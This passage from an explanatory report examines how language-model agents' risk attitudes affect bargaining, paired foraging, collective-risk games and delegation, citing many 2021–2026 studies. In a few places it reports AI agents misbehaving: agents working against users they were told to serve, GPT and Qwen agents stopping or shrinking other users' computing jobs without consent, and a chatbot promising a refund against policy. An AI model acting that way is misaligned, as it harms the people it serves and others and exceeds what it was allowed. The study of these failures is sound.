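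The researchers then gave the same starting positions to groups of language models and to groups of Bayesian agents, programs that calculate the offer with the highest average gain and update their estimates after each response. The models were GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024.

In the medium-difficulty version, people achieved 59% of the largest possible total gain and language models up to 62%. People made offers that looked fair but were refused more often, while the language models gave more away and usually reached a deal. The Bayesian agents made selfish offers that others often refused, yet they achieved 74% to 80% of the possible gain across all versions. We can't tell from this experiment how much of that result came from the Bayesian agents' boldness and how much from their better calculations.

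Caution could explain the models' generosity. Suppose a player values a blue chip at 20 cents and offers it to two others, who may value it at anything from 10 cents to $1 and accept any profitable trade. A risk-neutral seller should ask for about 65 cents, and both will refuse 38% of the time. A cautious seller with an exponent of 0.5 should ask for about 54 cents, and both will refuse only 24% of the time. The cautious seller earns about 2 cents less per offer on average.

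But a risk-neutral seller who wrongly believed that nobody valued the chip above 81 cents would also ask for 54. A model that had learned to be agreeable might do the same without weighing any risk. Qian and colleagues didn't separate these explanations. They also never mixed people, models and Bayesian agents in one group, so a generous model always faced other generous models. Against a bolder opponent, the same offers might have cost its principal much more.

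Evidence on negotiating personas is mixed. In Project Deal, aggressive instructions had no significant effect of their own on prices. But Qian and colleagues describe an experiment by Alex Imas, Kevin Lee and Sanjog Misra in which people wrote the prompts for their negotiating agents. Outcomes varied more than when people negotiated directly, so the prompts can matter a great deal.

Both results would make sense if specific instructions, such as an opening price or a limit, affect a deal more than a description of the agent's character does. A designer who wants an agent with an exponent of 0.5 could then work out the offers that exponent implies and put them in the prompt. In the chip example, she would tell the agent to ask for 54 cents instead of telling it to be cautious.

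## What happens when language-model agents with different risk attitudes decide together?

When a bold language-model agent and a more cautious one had to make a single risky choice together, they earned as much on average as two bold agents and had fewer losses. This result comes from *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026), the most direct experiment so far on mixed risk attitudes among such agents. Two moderately bold agents would probably have done just as well, so the result doesn't clearly favour mixing.

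### Two foragers and a predator

In the game, nine locations lie in a line with a predator at the far end. Location 1 is worth 1 point, location 2 is worth 4, and so on up to 81 points at location 9. If the predator attacks, the player loses 10 points instead. Attacks are more likely nearer the predator, but players have to learn the odds from experience. They face two predators, one more dangerous than the other.

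Each agent first played 120 rounds alone, then 60 rounds with a partner it couldn't talk to. In each paired round, each agent predicted its partner's choice and privately picked a location, and the pair went to the midpoint, rounded up. If one picked 3 and the other 6, both went to location 5. Each then received the reward or loss a lone player would have received there.

All 800 agents ran on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from 2024, and differed only in a short persona in the prompt. For each persona, Okada and colleagues fitted an exponent to the choices agents made alone. It works like the exponent *a* used so far, but applies separately to points won and points lost. With an exponent of 0.33, winning 81 points matters only about twice as much as losing 10.

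| Persona | What the prompt told the agent | Fitted exponent | Average location alone | Points per round alone | Rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | lean towards the bolder option | 1.40 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 58% |
| Neutral | weigh risk and safety about equally | 0.70 | 4.5 | 12.1 | 27% |
| Averse | choose the highest average payoff | 0.33 | 3.1 | 7.7 | 15% |

The name of the "averse" persona is misleading, because an agent that chooses the highest average payoff is risk-neutral. These agents did this badly, earning about half as much as the risky ones. They may therefore have been cautious because they misjudged the danger, rather than because they disliked risk.

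Okada and colleagues also tried two personas that did include instructions to be cautious. All 100 agents with those personas stayed at location 1 in every round, so the researchers left these personas out of the main experiment. The agents' behavior, like that of the retrained Mistral model that refused every bet, looks more like a rule against risk than moderate caution.

### What the mixed pairs earned

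The researchers ran 100 pairs of each of four kinds and 50 pairs without any persona. The table lists the results and the average of the two partners' exponents.

| Pair | Average exponent | Average joint location | Points per agent per round | Rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky–risky | 1.40 | 7.1 | 15.69 | 56% |
| Risky–neutral | 1.05 | 6.0 | 15.79 | 44% |
| Risky–averse | 0.86 | 5.9 | 15.86 | 42% |
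| Averse–neutral | 0.51 | 4.3 | 11.48 | 26% |
| No persona | 0.65 | 4.2 | 11.40 | 23% |

Pairs with one risky member earned slightly more than pairs with two, but the largest difference, 0.17 points, is about a third of its standard error. The fall in attacks from 56% to 42% is far too large to be due to chance.

Both results follow from where the pairs ended up. Location 6, with a 43% chance of attack, yields about 16 points on average, and so does location 7, with a 56% chance. Two identical agents that preferred location 6 would have earned the same as the mixed pairs and met the predator equally often.

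The experiment had no such pair. It also had no averse–averse or neutral–neutral pairs, so the average attitude changed whenever the mix did. The closest thing to a control is the pairs without a persona, whose members were instructed alike and had an average exponent of 0.65. These pairs went to almost the same location as the averse–neutral pairs and earned almost the same amount, so mixing attitudes made no visible difference in that comparison.

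Pairing agents with different risk attitudes improves on letting each act alone. Risky and averse agents averaged 11.2 points alone and 15.9 when paired, a gain of 4.7, while two risky agents gained only 1.0. Alone, the averse agents stopped too early and the risky ones went slightly too far, so taking the midpoint partly cancelled their errors. The midpoint can't correct errors that both partners make in the same direction.

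Mixing risk attitudes can also be useful when prompts are the only way to set them. None of the eight personas that Okada and colleagues tried produced an exponent between 0.70 and 1.40, but combining a risky agent with a more cautious one gave a middle level of risk that no single persona did. Fine-tuning, or a few lines of code that apply an exponent, could produce that level without a second agent.

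The rules also didn't let the bolder partner take on more of the risk in return for a payment, which is the main way a difference in risk attitude can create value. This was because both partners met the same predator and received the same result.

### Whether the cautious partner gained

When paired with a risky agent, a risk-averse agent roughly doubled its average reward, from 7.7 to 15.9 points, and its attack rate rose from 15% to 42%. Whether its principal would welcome the change depends on why the agent was cautious.

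Suppose the cautious agent's fitted exponent of 0.33 matches its principal's own attitude to risk. A rough calculation from the averages then puts the certainty equivalent of a round at about 3 points when the agent plays alone and only about 1 when it plays in the pair. For the risky partner's principal, with an exponent of 1.40, it falls from about 25 points to 21. Both principals became worse off, even though both agents' average points rose, because the midpoint rule moved each agent away from the part of the line it had already found to suit it.

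If the risk-averse agent's principal is risk-neutral, as the persona's wording suggests, then the partner corrected a mistake the agent had been making, and the principal gains the full 8 points. The same behaviour therefore supports opposite conclusions, and the reward table doesn't show which is right. A researcher could have found out which by asking the agents how likely they thought an attack was at each location.

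### Compromise by people and by agents

The game comes from *Blame and Compromise During Risky Dyadic Foraging*, which reports two preregistered studies with 250 and 514 human participants. Most participants moved their choices towards their partners'. Okada and colleagues analysed both sets of data in the same way. In each pair, they called the member who had chosen lower locations when alone cautious and the other bold.

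| Average movement, in locations | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious member, towards the partner | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| Bold member, towards the partner | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Next move towards the partner, for each location between them | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| Response when the partner moves one location closer | 0.15 closer | 0.02 closer, not significant |
| Extra retreat after an attack | 0.36 | 0.04 |

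The bold member conceded more when people decided together, but the cautious member conceded more when agents did. A likely reason is that advancing from location 3 to location 6 roughly doubled the average reward, while retreating from 7 to 6 hardly changed it. Okada and colleagues likewise found that agents were more likely to compromise when doing so increased their rewards.

Cautious agents may also have learned more about the danger. When playing alone, they had rarely gone beyond the first few locations, but in a pair they repeatedly saw what happened further along. Some of the shift in their behavior could therefore reflect a change in risk perception rather than risk attitude.

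People also tended to make concessions when the other player did. *Coming to a Consensus During Risky Decision-Making*, Caltech's account of the human study, describes how this reciprocity reinforces compromise. Agents showed no detectable reciprocity. With 44,800 rounds of data, the estimate is precise enough to rule out a response more than about a quarter as strong as that of people.

If its partner never concedes in return, a cautious agent that keeps conceding will end up with the partner's preferred level of risk.

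The midpoint rule hid much of this. Okada and colleagues estimated how much weight each agent put on its partner's preference, where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means matching it completely. The average was 0.34 for people and 0.21 for agents. It was 0.00 for agents in risky–neutral pairs, so they ended up in the middle mainly because of the midpoint rule.

A rule that averages proposals also rewards exaggeration. An agent that wants location 7 and expects its partner to pick 3 should pick 9, which brings the pair to 6. If its partner anticipates this and picks 1, they end up at 5, and neither has stated its real preference. A quarter of the agents, compared with 18% of people, had a negative weight, meaning they tended to pull against their partner. A principal who wanted more risk would have a reason to send an agent bolder than herself, as in bargaining.

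After each round, the players also divided the credit or blame. People claimed more credit for successes than blame for failures, and those with the strongest bias compromised least. According to Caltech, two strongly biased partners could fall into a cycle of pulling in opposite directions. Agents showed a weaker bias, and it no longer predicted how much they compromised once the researchers accounted for the distance between partners. The agents answered "equally both of us" in 74% of rounds. A designer can therefore learn more about whether two agents will work well together from their moves than from asking them who was responsible.

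### Six agents and a shared loss

A group in the collective-risk game can fail to reach its target, whereas a pair that must go to the midpoint always reaches a decision. Huynh and colleagues, whose equilibrium result set the limits on what a neutral player would give, also ran 3,950 games with five commercial models. They used the same rules and target of 120 as before.

In the first games, all six players were copies of one model, and the researchers varied the chance of loss from 0% to 100%. The table shows what each copy gave on average. In the last three columns, the prompt used neutral wording and added that only the player's own final cash mattered.

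| Model | 0% risk | 10% and 90% risk, averaged | Own cash only, 0% risk | Own cash only, 10% risk | Own cash only, 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 19.9 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 35.1 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

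With the ordinary prompt, four of the five models gave close to an equal share of the target at every risk above zero. Four models also gave when there was no risk at all, which no degree of caution can justify because the money protected nothing. Great caution could explain the giving at risks above zero, but for giving 20 to be worthwhile at a 10% risk, a player would need an exponent of about 0.15 or less, far below the 0.5 to 0.7 typical of people.

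When asked separately, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna could mostly identify which plan paid more on average, and they changed their answers as the risk changed. But they still gave nearly the same amount at each level of risk. Even with the instruction about cash, only GPT-5.6 Luna moved from giving little at low risk to giving a full share at high risk.

Huynh and colleagues suggest that an equal split may act as a focal point. When they removed the two phrases in the prompt that hinted at an equal split, no model gave less. Gemini still gave exactly 2 per round, which it could calculate from the target and the number of players.

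An agent that gives a fair share out of habit isn't weighing the loss against the cost, so making it slightly bolder might change nothing. None of the models had a persona, and nobody measured their risk attitudes. Choosing models from different developers may not add much variety in risk attitudes, since *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) found that models cluster in a narrow part of the human range.

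### When one member stops paying

Huynh and colleagues then put two models in the same group. They ran 1,500 games covering all ten pairings, with one to five players of the first model and the rest of the second, at risks of 10%, 50% and 90%. These games show what happens when members follow different habits, which is not the same as having different risk attitudes.

Qwen caused most of the failures. It usually gave 2 in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. Six copies of Qwen therefore raised about 108, one round of payments short of the target. One such player was often enough to make an otherwise successful group fail.

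| Model | Groups of six copies that reached the target | Groups of five copies and one Qwen that reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60 of 60 | 30 of 30 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 60 of 60 | 11 of 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 47 of 60 | 9 of 30 |
| Grok 4.20 | 60 of 60 | 30 of 30 |

When a mixed group had exactly 108 before the last round, Qwen gave nothing in 92% of decisions, compared with 0.1% for Gemini. Of the 323 mixed groups containing Qwen that missed the target, 298 would have reached it if Qwen had given 2 instead of nothing in the last round and everyone else had given the same amount.

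Qwen skipped the last payment as often when the group needed it as when the others' fair shares were already enough. Skipping kept Qwen's money and left the group exposed, but a bold agent would respond to the difference between those cases. Qwen's skipping was a habit tied to the round number, and a designer would fix it with an instruction or a check on the running total, not by adjusting a risk attitude.

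The exact equal split wastes no money but leaves no margin for a shortfall. At a 90% risk, six copies of Gemini keep 20 units each on average, but when Qwen replaces one of them, the other five average only 9.2. Claude's groups usually give slightly more than they need to, so six copies keep 18.9 each, and when Qwen replaces one, the other five still average 18.6. Giving up about 1 unit per member protects the group from losing more than half its money.

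One mixture, of Qwen and Grok, did much better than either model alone. Qwen contributes too little at the end, and Grok keeps contributing after the group has reached the target. The results at a 90% risk were as follows:

| Group | Average expected money per player |
|---|---|
| Six Qwen | 2.2 |
| Three Qwen and three Grok | 15.9 |
| Six Grok | 2.6 |
| Six Gemini | 20.0 |

Grok's extra payments cover Qwen's missing ones, and Grok is no longer grouped with five others that also overpay. The mixed group's average comes from only ten games, but the gap is very large. Mixing the models helped here, though the mixed group did not beat the best uniform group. No mixture could have, because Gemini's 20 is the most that any group can keep at that risk.

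The gain is also uneven. The three Qwen players in the mixed group averaged 20.1 each, and the three Grok players averaged 11.7. Other models also took advantage of Grok. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, gave about 19 beside five players of another model but only 10.5 beside five copies of Grok. An agent that gives generously may leave its principal worse off by letting other people's agents give less.

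### Which agents people would keep

Even if a designer found a useful mixture, it might not last, because people can switch to whichever agent seems to earn most. Huynh and colleagues simulated this switching using the results of their games. Each agent compares its average payoff with another's and is more likely to copy the other's model if the other earned more. New models arrive rarely, so the agents almost always all end up using one model before the next appears.

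The result depends on how many agents are available for comparison. In the table, the percentage before each semicolon is the share of time that the leading model makes up the whole population, and the percentage after it is the share of groups that reach the target.

| Risk | Population of 6, all in one group | Population of 30, in random groups | A model picked at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Qwen 89%; 9% | Qwen 100%; 0% | 76% |
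| 50% | Qwen 66%; 28% | Gemini 100%; 100% | 75% |
| 90% | Qwen 47%; 47% | Gemini 100%; 100% | 76% |

Within a group, the member who gives least always keeps the most, whether or not the group succeeds. Everyone faces the same loss with the same probability, so members differ only in how much they gave. Comparing agents with their own groupmates therefore favors the model that gives least, even though it makes the whole group worse off.

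In a larger population, agents also compare themselves with members of other groups. As Qwen spreads, more Qwen agents end up in the same groups, and those groups miss the target. Gemini players in other groups reach it and keep 20 each. The advantage shifts from Qwen to Gemini once the population has seven agents at a 90% risk, or eight at a 50% risk.

At a 10% risk, a group does best if nobody gives anything, which leaves each player with 36 on average, so the low success rates are not a sign of harm. A population of Qwen keeps 19.5, far below 36 but better than the 17.0 from a model picked at random.

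A platform that ranks agents by how much they earned compared with others in the same deal would thus encourage people to choose the least cooperative one. Ranking them across many separate groups would be safer at moderate and high risk. In the simulation, new models are assumed to arrive only rarely, so a single model dominates nearly all the time, and the results can't show whether a stable mixture would survive. The ranking also depends on the prompt, since how often Qwen skipped the last round varied a lot with the wording.

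### When the agents talk first

The agents in these experiments saw one another's past choices but never discussed them. Discussion can change how much risk a group takes. In *Better together?*, an experiment with 29 pairs of people, pairs chose a small safe reward over a larger risky one less often than individuals did. They also chose the option with the higher average payoff more often, and this change was about twice as large. Talking may have made them better at calculating as well as bolder.

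Discussion doesn't always change how people respond to risk, though. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, used GPT-4o to simulate people discussing foreign-policy decisions. One task offered a safe and a risky response to an epidemic and described the results as either lives saved or lives lost. People tend to take more risk when the same results are described as losses. In some groups, a leader made the final choice after hearing the advisers. In others, the members were equals and the decision was the median of their final answers.

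In the original experiment with people, neither discussion among equals nor advice to a leader significantly reduced this tendency. Across this task and two others, changing the scenario moved simulated and human groups in the same direction in five of six comparisons. These comparisons test how groups respond to such changes, so they can't show whether a mixed group takes more or less risk than a uniform one.

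The rule for combining opinions can matter as much as who is in the group. Suppose four agents would choose location 3 on the foraging line and a fifth, bolder agent would choose 7. If the group uses the median, the result is 3 and the bold agent has no effect. If it uses the average, the result is 3.8, a small shift. If the bold agent is the leader, the group may go to 7. A designer who adds one bold agent to a cautious team therefore needs to know which rule the team will follow to predict whether its decisions will change.

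Discussion may also remove the differences the designer put in, as it did among the panels of reviewing agents described earlier. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave agents different facts and followed them through several rounds of discussion. The agents' positions converged, and up to 72% of the facts that mattered most to the issue dropped out of the conversation.

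These discussions were about ethical questions and the news. If the same happened in a negotiation, agents would lose some of the information they need to judge a risk while appearing to agree about it. If each agent wrote down its estimate and preferred choice before any discussion, there would at least be a record of where they differed.

Discussion can also change the choices of identical agents. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) found that copies of a model became more willing to accept harm to a few people for the benefit of many after six rounds of discussion. The study tested moral choices, not risk attitudes, but a designer who has measured one agent's risk attitude alone shouldn't assume that a group of its copies will act on it after talking to each other.

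### A comparison with equal averages

None of these experiments compares a mixed team of language-model agents with a uniform team that has the same average risk attitude. *LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates* (2025), which covers a similar subject, tells an agent that it is risk-averse or risk-seeking and counts how often the agent chooses the safe option in a coordination game. This measures how one agent responds to a label, so it doesn't show how well a mixed team performs.

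Okada and colleagues already have most of what a fair comparison needs. One of the personas they tested and then dropped had a fitted exponent of 0.57, so two agents with that persona would be a reasonable uniform match for an averse–neutral pair, whose average exponent is 0.51. Any difference in earnings would probably be small under the midpoint rule, since pairs without a persona earned nearly the same as averse–neutral pairs.

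A more informative version would drop that rule. The two agents would have to agree on a location and would earn nothing if they failed. The bolder agent could offer to take on more of the losses in return for a larger share of the gains. Mixed pairs could then do better than matched pairs by sharing risk, or worse by failing to agree.

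## Whose risk attitude should an agent carry?

Even if a mixed team of agents earned more than a matched uniform team, some principals might have agents bolder or more timid than they are. A designer therefore has to decide whether each agent should copy its principal's risk attitude or carry one chosen for the group. Copying is complicated because people who act through an agent don't always behave as they would in person.

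### Acting through an agent

In *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas*, Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2021) had people play the collective-risk game, at a 90% risk, only through software. Ninety participants each picked one of five programs, labelled only with letters. Three programs gave 0, 2 or 4 in every round. The fourth gave only if the other players had given no more than 10 in total in the previous round, and the fifth only if they had given at least 10. Another 48 participants set their program's rules themselves.

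Thirteen of the 15 groups that picked programs and 7 of the 8 that set their own rules reached the target, compared with 8 of the 12 in which people played for themselves. This is weak evidence that delegation helps. If delegation made no difference, at least four of the seven failures would still fall among the 12 groups without it about one time in six. But the program that never gave was picked less often than a model of people's own play predicted, possibly because participants had to commit before seeing anyone hold back and couldn't retaliate during the game.

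In *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (2025), Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues ran a larger experiment at a 50% risk. They put 460 people into 115 groups of four and gave each group a target of 80. Some groups used programs that responded to what the other players had given in the previous round, and which nobody could change during a game. When players could give only 0, 2 or 4 per round, groups with programs gave more than groups without them, but reached the target no more often. When players could also give 1 or 3, both kinds of group gave about the same, but only about half of the groups with programs reached the target, compared with 91% of those without.

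The programs aimed at roughly the right total but often missed it, and a near miss leaves players worse off on average than giving nothing. If four players give 19.5 each, their total of 78 falls just short, and they have an even chance of keeping the 20.5 they each have left, or about 10 on average. Had they given nothing, they would have averaged 20. People playing for themselves could see the shortfall and make it up. A language-model agent can also read the running total, but Qwen often skipped the last payment even when its group needed it.

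Both experiments show that people can decide one thing in advance and do another in the middle of a game, although neither measured risk attitudes. A company that copied its customers' past behaviour could therefore build different agents from one that asked customers what they wanted.

In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) let people decide how much to hand over to a language model. The 243 participants played the chip-trading game described earlier in groups of three. Each person played three games, with a different kind of help from the same model in each. An advisor suggested moves that the player could edit, a coach commented on the player's own plan, and a delegate moved without asking for approval. Players could ignore the help on any turn.

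Groups in an earlier experiment without AI had achieved 54% of the largest possible gain. Groups with access to a delegate achieved about 8 percentage points more, though the increase is not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The advisor and the coach made no clear difference. Yet 44% of participants said they would choose the advisor next time, and only 19% said they would choose the delegate. Most participants in the study by Domingos and colleagues also said they would rather play for themselves in future.

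About half of the delegates' estimated benefit went to people who never used one to make an offer. These people were 35% of the players in the delegate games. On average, each earned more than a player without AI by 3.9% of the largest possible group gain, compared with only 2.2% for players who did use a delegate. Good offers can help the people who receive them, but Zhu and colleagues warn that better bargainers may have chosen to play without help. In the advisor games, people who made all their own offers gained nothing, although the other players made about as many successful offers with AI help.

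Players who used the advisor changed 29% of its suggested offers. About half of those changes made the trade smaller and 37% made it larger. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to risk aversion and norms of fair exchange, but players may also have been rushed, since the model took about 11 seconds of each 60-second turn. If the players were cautious, some of these changes may have been right for them despite reducing the group's earnings.

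### The case for copying the principal

The strongest reason to copy a principal's attitude is that she bears the loss. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a cautious client whose financial adviser secretly stakes her retirement savings on a very risky bet and wins. If her caution is only a strategy for getting money, she has lost nothing. If she also cares about keeping her savings safe, the adviser has taken that safety from her even though she is richer. The first view allows a designer to choose a better strategy for her, while the second favours copying her attitude.

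Whose risk attitude an agent should carry also depends on its role. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish representatives, such as lawyers and personal assistants, from people hired only to get a result, such as travel agents. Other people treat a representative's choices as the client's own, so a representative should choose much as the client would. An agent that makes binding offers in someone's name is closer to a lawyer than to a travel agent. Its promises can also be expensive. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe how a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada pay a refund that its chatbot had promised against company policy.

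Copying the principal's risk attitude also makes it easier to check an agent's loyalty. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) tested agents that read a user's inbox and profile before recommending options such as flights, and found that an agent could work against the user even when its prompt told it to act in her best interest. If an agent is supposed to share its principal's risk attitude, she can compare its choices with what she would have done. If a designer has given it a different one, she can't easily tell whether a bad deal came from disloyalty or from that attitude working as intended.

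Assigned attitudes can also waste money, as when invented differences raised Ana and Ben's combined cost of risk from 5 to 6.25.

It is less clear which of a person's attitudes to copy. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* points out that someone may gamble with money but not with health, and that most people are more cautious with real money than in hypothetical choices. An agent based on a questionnaire about imaginary bets could therefore be too bold. A person can also have conflicting attitudes about the same money. Clatterbuck and colleagues give the example of a saver who wants each investment to be safe but also fears having too little at retirement. These attitudes conflict because safe investments usually grow more slowly.

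Agents also have to guess much of a user's risk attitude. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) notes that they infer preferences from prompts, past behaviour and demographic information, and that models are less reliable at acting on uncommon preferences. Agents may therefore be least accurate at copying the attitudes of people far from the average, who have the most to gain from an agent that copies them.

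Lara Buchak proposes using the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable when a principal's own attitude is unknown. This may suit an investment, but it is not a safe default in bargaining, where the more cautious side usually gets less money.

### The designer's view of many bets

In *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf* (2021), Thoma uses the term "moral proxy problem" for the question of whom an artificial agent stands in for. Thoma gives the example of a rescue centre that can send its team to only one of two accidents. The team will certainly save one person at the first accident, and has an even chance of saving three people or nobody at the second. Thoma argues that it is neither irrational nor immoral to choose the certain rescue, although the gamble saves 1.5 people on average.

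Now suppose a designer has to program 100 such choices at once, with independent outcomes. Always choosing the certain rescue saves 100 people. Always gambling saves 150 on average, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. From the designer's position, caution looks unreasonable. Thoma thinks it is not obvious which position to adopt, and that the answer may vary from one use to another.

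The argument is more persuasive for a rescue service than for agents handling private money. The service counts every life equally, but one person's gains don't repay another's losses unless someone transfers the money.

Suppose 1,000 principals each have 100, and each agent can take an independent bet with an even chance of winning 200 or losing 100. Each bet gains 50 on average, so the group's expected gain is 50,000. The chance that the group loses money overall is less than one in a trillion trillion, but about 500 principals will lose everything they had. For a principal with an exponent of 0.5, the bet has a certainty equivalent of 75, which is less than the 100 they would keep by not betting.

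| | Nobody bets | Everyone bets and keeps their own result | Everyone bets and shares the results equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total money | 100,000 | about 150,000 | about 150,000 |
| People left with nothing | none | about 500 | none |
| Certainty equivalent for each person, exponent 0.5 | 100 | 75 | about 150 |

Pooling makes the designer's policy good for the principals too, even with fewer than 1,000 people. Sharing with one other person raises the certainty equivalent of betting to about 109, and sharing among ten raises it to about 146. Agents that copied these cautious principals would refuse the bet alone but accept it as part of a pool. So the designer could get the extra money by arranging the pool, without making any agent bolder than its principal.

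Pooling doesn't reduce the risk if one event decides every bet, as a flood would for houses on the same street. The 1,000 principals would then gain 200,000 or lose 100,000 together, with equal chances. Thoma's argument for risk neutrality also assumes independent outcomes, so it doesn't apply to agents facing a shared disaster.

A principal who takes many small bets pools the risk herself. Suppose Ana has 10,000 and her agent takes 100 of these bets in a year. The chance that she loses money overall is below 0.1%, so a risk-neutral agent would suit her even if she is cautious. An agent that applied an exponent of 0.5 to her whole wealth would also accept every bet in almost any year, so copying her attitude and taking the designer's view lead to nearly the same choices here.

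Principals may also have their own reasons to accept a common setting. Thoma describes owners of self-driving cars who might each choose a selfish setting, although they would all prefer everyone to have a considerate one. The six shopkeepers are in a similar position if all are cautious. Each could gain by sending a visibly bolder agent, but if too many do, nobody builds the barrier, so they might all agree that no agent may be bolder than its principal. That would be a reason to set shared limits on agents rather than to deliberately give them different attitudes.

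### Who gets the cautious agent?

Assigned attitudes can be unfair even when the group gains. In another of Thoma's examples, a car can stay in its lane, with a 0.3% chance of killing one pedestrian, or change lanes, with a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car. Over 100,000 such cases, always changing lanes reduces expected deaths from 300 to 200, but it moves the danger from pedestrians to people in other cars.

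The group facing a 40% risk of flooding has a similar problem. The three principals with cautious agents keep 16 each, and the other three keep 24. Assigning the cautious agents by lot would give every principal the same chance of each outcome. Thoma notes that if one of two people must suffer a harm, tossing a coin seems fairer than choosing one, although expected utility theory treats the two as equally good. For a principal with an exponent of 0.5, an even chance of 16 or 24 is as good as a certain 19.8, which is almost as good as a certain 20. Over a long series of deals, taking turns with the cautious agents would also even out what the principals actually keep.

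But a fair lottery doesn't make the arrangement worthwhile. If all six principals are risk-neutral, the barrier costs them more than it saves on average, so no payments among them could make everyone better off. If all six have an exponent of 0.5, they gain from the barrier, and the three who keep 24 could each pay 4 to one of the others. Everyone would then have 20, the same as if every agent had copied its principal's risk attitude and given an equal share.

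Compensation is more useful when assigned attitudes increase the total payoff. In the coordination game described earlier, making 34 of 100 neutral agents very bold eventually raised everyone's payoff from 2 to 4. The bold agents' principals lose money at first, while most partners still play safe. The other principals could repay those losses from their later gains if they had agreed to beforehand.

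### What the other side should know

A principal can't consent to a setting she doesn't know about. But if her agent's caution is public, the other side can use it to get a better deal. Suppose a seller's agent with an exponent of 0.5 expects a gain of 60 from a sale. If the buyer convinces it that there is a 20% chance of the talks collapsing, it will accept 40 instead. A risk-neutral agent would hold out, because an 80% chance of 60 is worth 48 on average. If the buyer was bluffing, the agent's caution has cost its principal 20.

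One answer is to tell the principal about the setting and keep it from everyone else. A platform would probably have to make this a rule, because principals with bold agents would want to advertise that they were bold, and opponents would then assume that any agent not advertised as bold was cautious. Even with the rule, opponents might work out an agent's attitude from its offers over many deals. A principal could limit the damage by setting a lowest acceptable price, which ordinary code would enforce however the agent responded to the other side's threats.

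### Letting principals choose

Principals who dislike an assigned attitude may override it. The mixed group facing the flood is especially vulnerable because it misses its target if even one principal resets her cautious agent to neutral. A risk-neutral principal would have good reason to do so, since she does better on average if nobody builds the barrier.

Instead, each principal could make a binding commitment beforehand to use a cautious agent if at least two others did the same. In this game, a principal with an exponent of 0.5 gains by agreeing, while a risk-neutral principal loses, so those who agreed would mostly be cautious already. The assigned attitudes would then be close to those copied from the principals, and the group might not get the mixture its designer wanted.

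As a compromise, Zhu and colleagues suggest holding a delegate's offer briefly, then sending it unless the user vetoes it. This would keep some of the speed of full delegation, but a user who felt she had to check every offer would lose much of that benefit.

Clatterbuck and colleagues list seven ways for developers and users to share control, from agents that fully copy their users' risk attitudes to a single attitude fixed for everyone. In between, an agent might copy its user's attitude within limits, start from a default that gradually adapts to the user, or become more cautious when the stakes are high. Limits make sense when a user's attitude endangers others, such as when a driver wants a self-driving car to go far above the speed limit.

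Clatterbuck and colleagues also describe offering users a menu, as investment firms already do. They reproduce a guide by the broker Charles Schwab that compares three hypothetical portfolios from 1970 to 2014. The conservative one returned 8.1% a year, with a largest loss of 14%, while the aggressive one returned 10.0%, with a largest loss of 44.4%. A negotiation platform could show the average price each setting had achieved, how often talks had failed and the worst result. Most people could choose from such a list more easily than they could choose an exponent. The platform would have to update the figures, though, because the results of a bold setting depend on how many other people choose it.

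### One agent for everyone

A group could also share a single agent. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent that served every user with teams in which each user had a separate agent. In its 77 scenarios, run with up to five models, users competed for a computing budget, a place in a queue of software changes, a clinic appointment, or a say in a group order or booking. Teams that could exchange messages did worse than the shared agent in all four settings. The table shows results for Claude Opus 5, as a percentage of the best possible outcome.

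| Task | One shared agent | A separate agent for each user | Separate agents with the best instructions tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging software changes before a deadline | 92% | 81% | 97% |
| Booking urgent patients | 84% | 71% | 95% |

With the computing budget, the shared agent achieved 64% and the team 30%. Agents were less likely to act at all as teams grew. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66% of agents in teams of four acted at some point, but only 10% in teams of 16. Adding a lead agent told to rank jobs by value let teams for four or eight users outperform the shared agent.

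In the group orders and bookings, one user made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish, and the shared agent honoured it about twice as often as the teams did. In the teams, the request was nearly always sent to the agent that placed the order, but that agent often acted before receiving it. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed attempts with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 honoured the request 73% of the time, compared with 46% in an ordinary rerun. Many of the separate agents' failures therefore came from poor procedures that a platform could fix while leaving each user with her own agent.

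The group's score can also hide harm to individual users. In the computing task, agents built on the GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario.

None of these scenarios varied risk attitudes, and a shared agent would still have to handle differences in risk attitude between its principals. If Ana has a risk tolerance of 10 and Ben 30, the agent could immediately give her 25% of the festival stall's risk and him 75%. But a range of payments from Ben to Ana would leave both better off than an equal split, and every extra euro for one comes from the other. An agent that owes loyalty to both can't get each the best payment. Ana and Ben would have to agree on a rule in advance, such as dividing the gain equally.

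### A mediator after the deal

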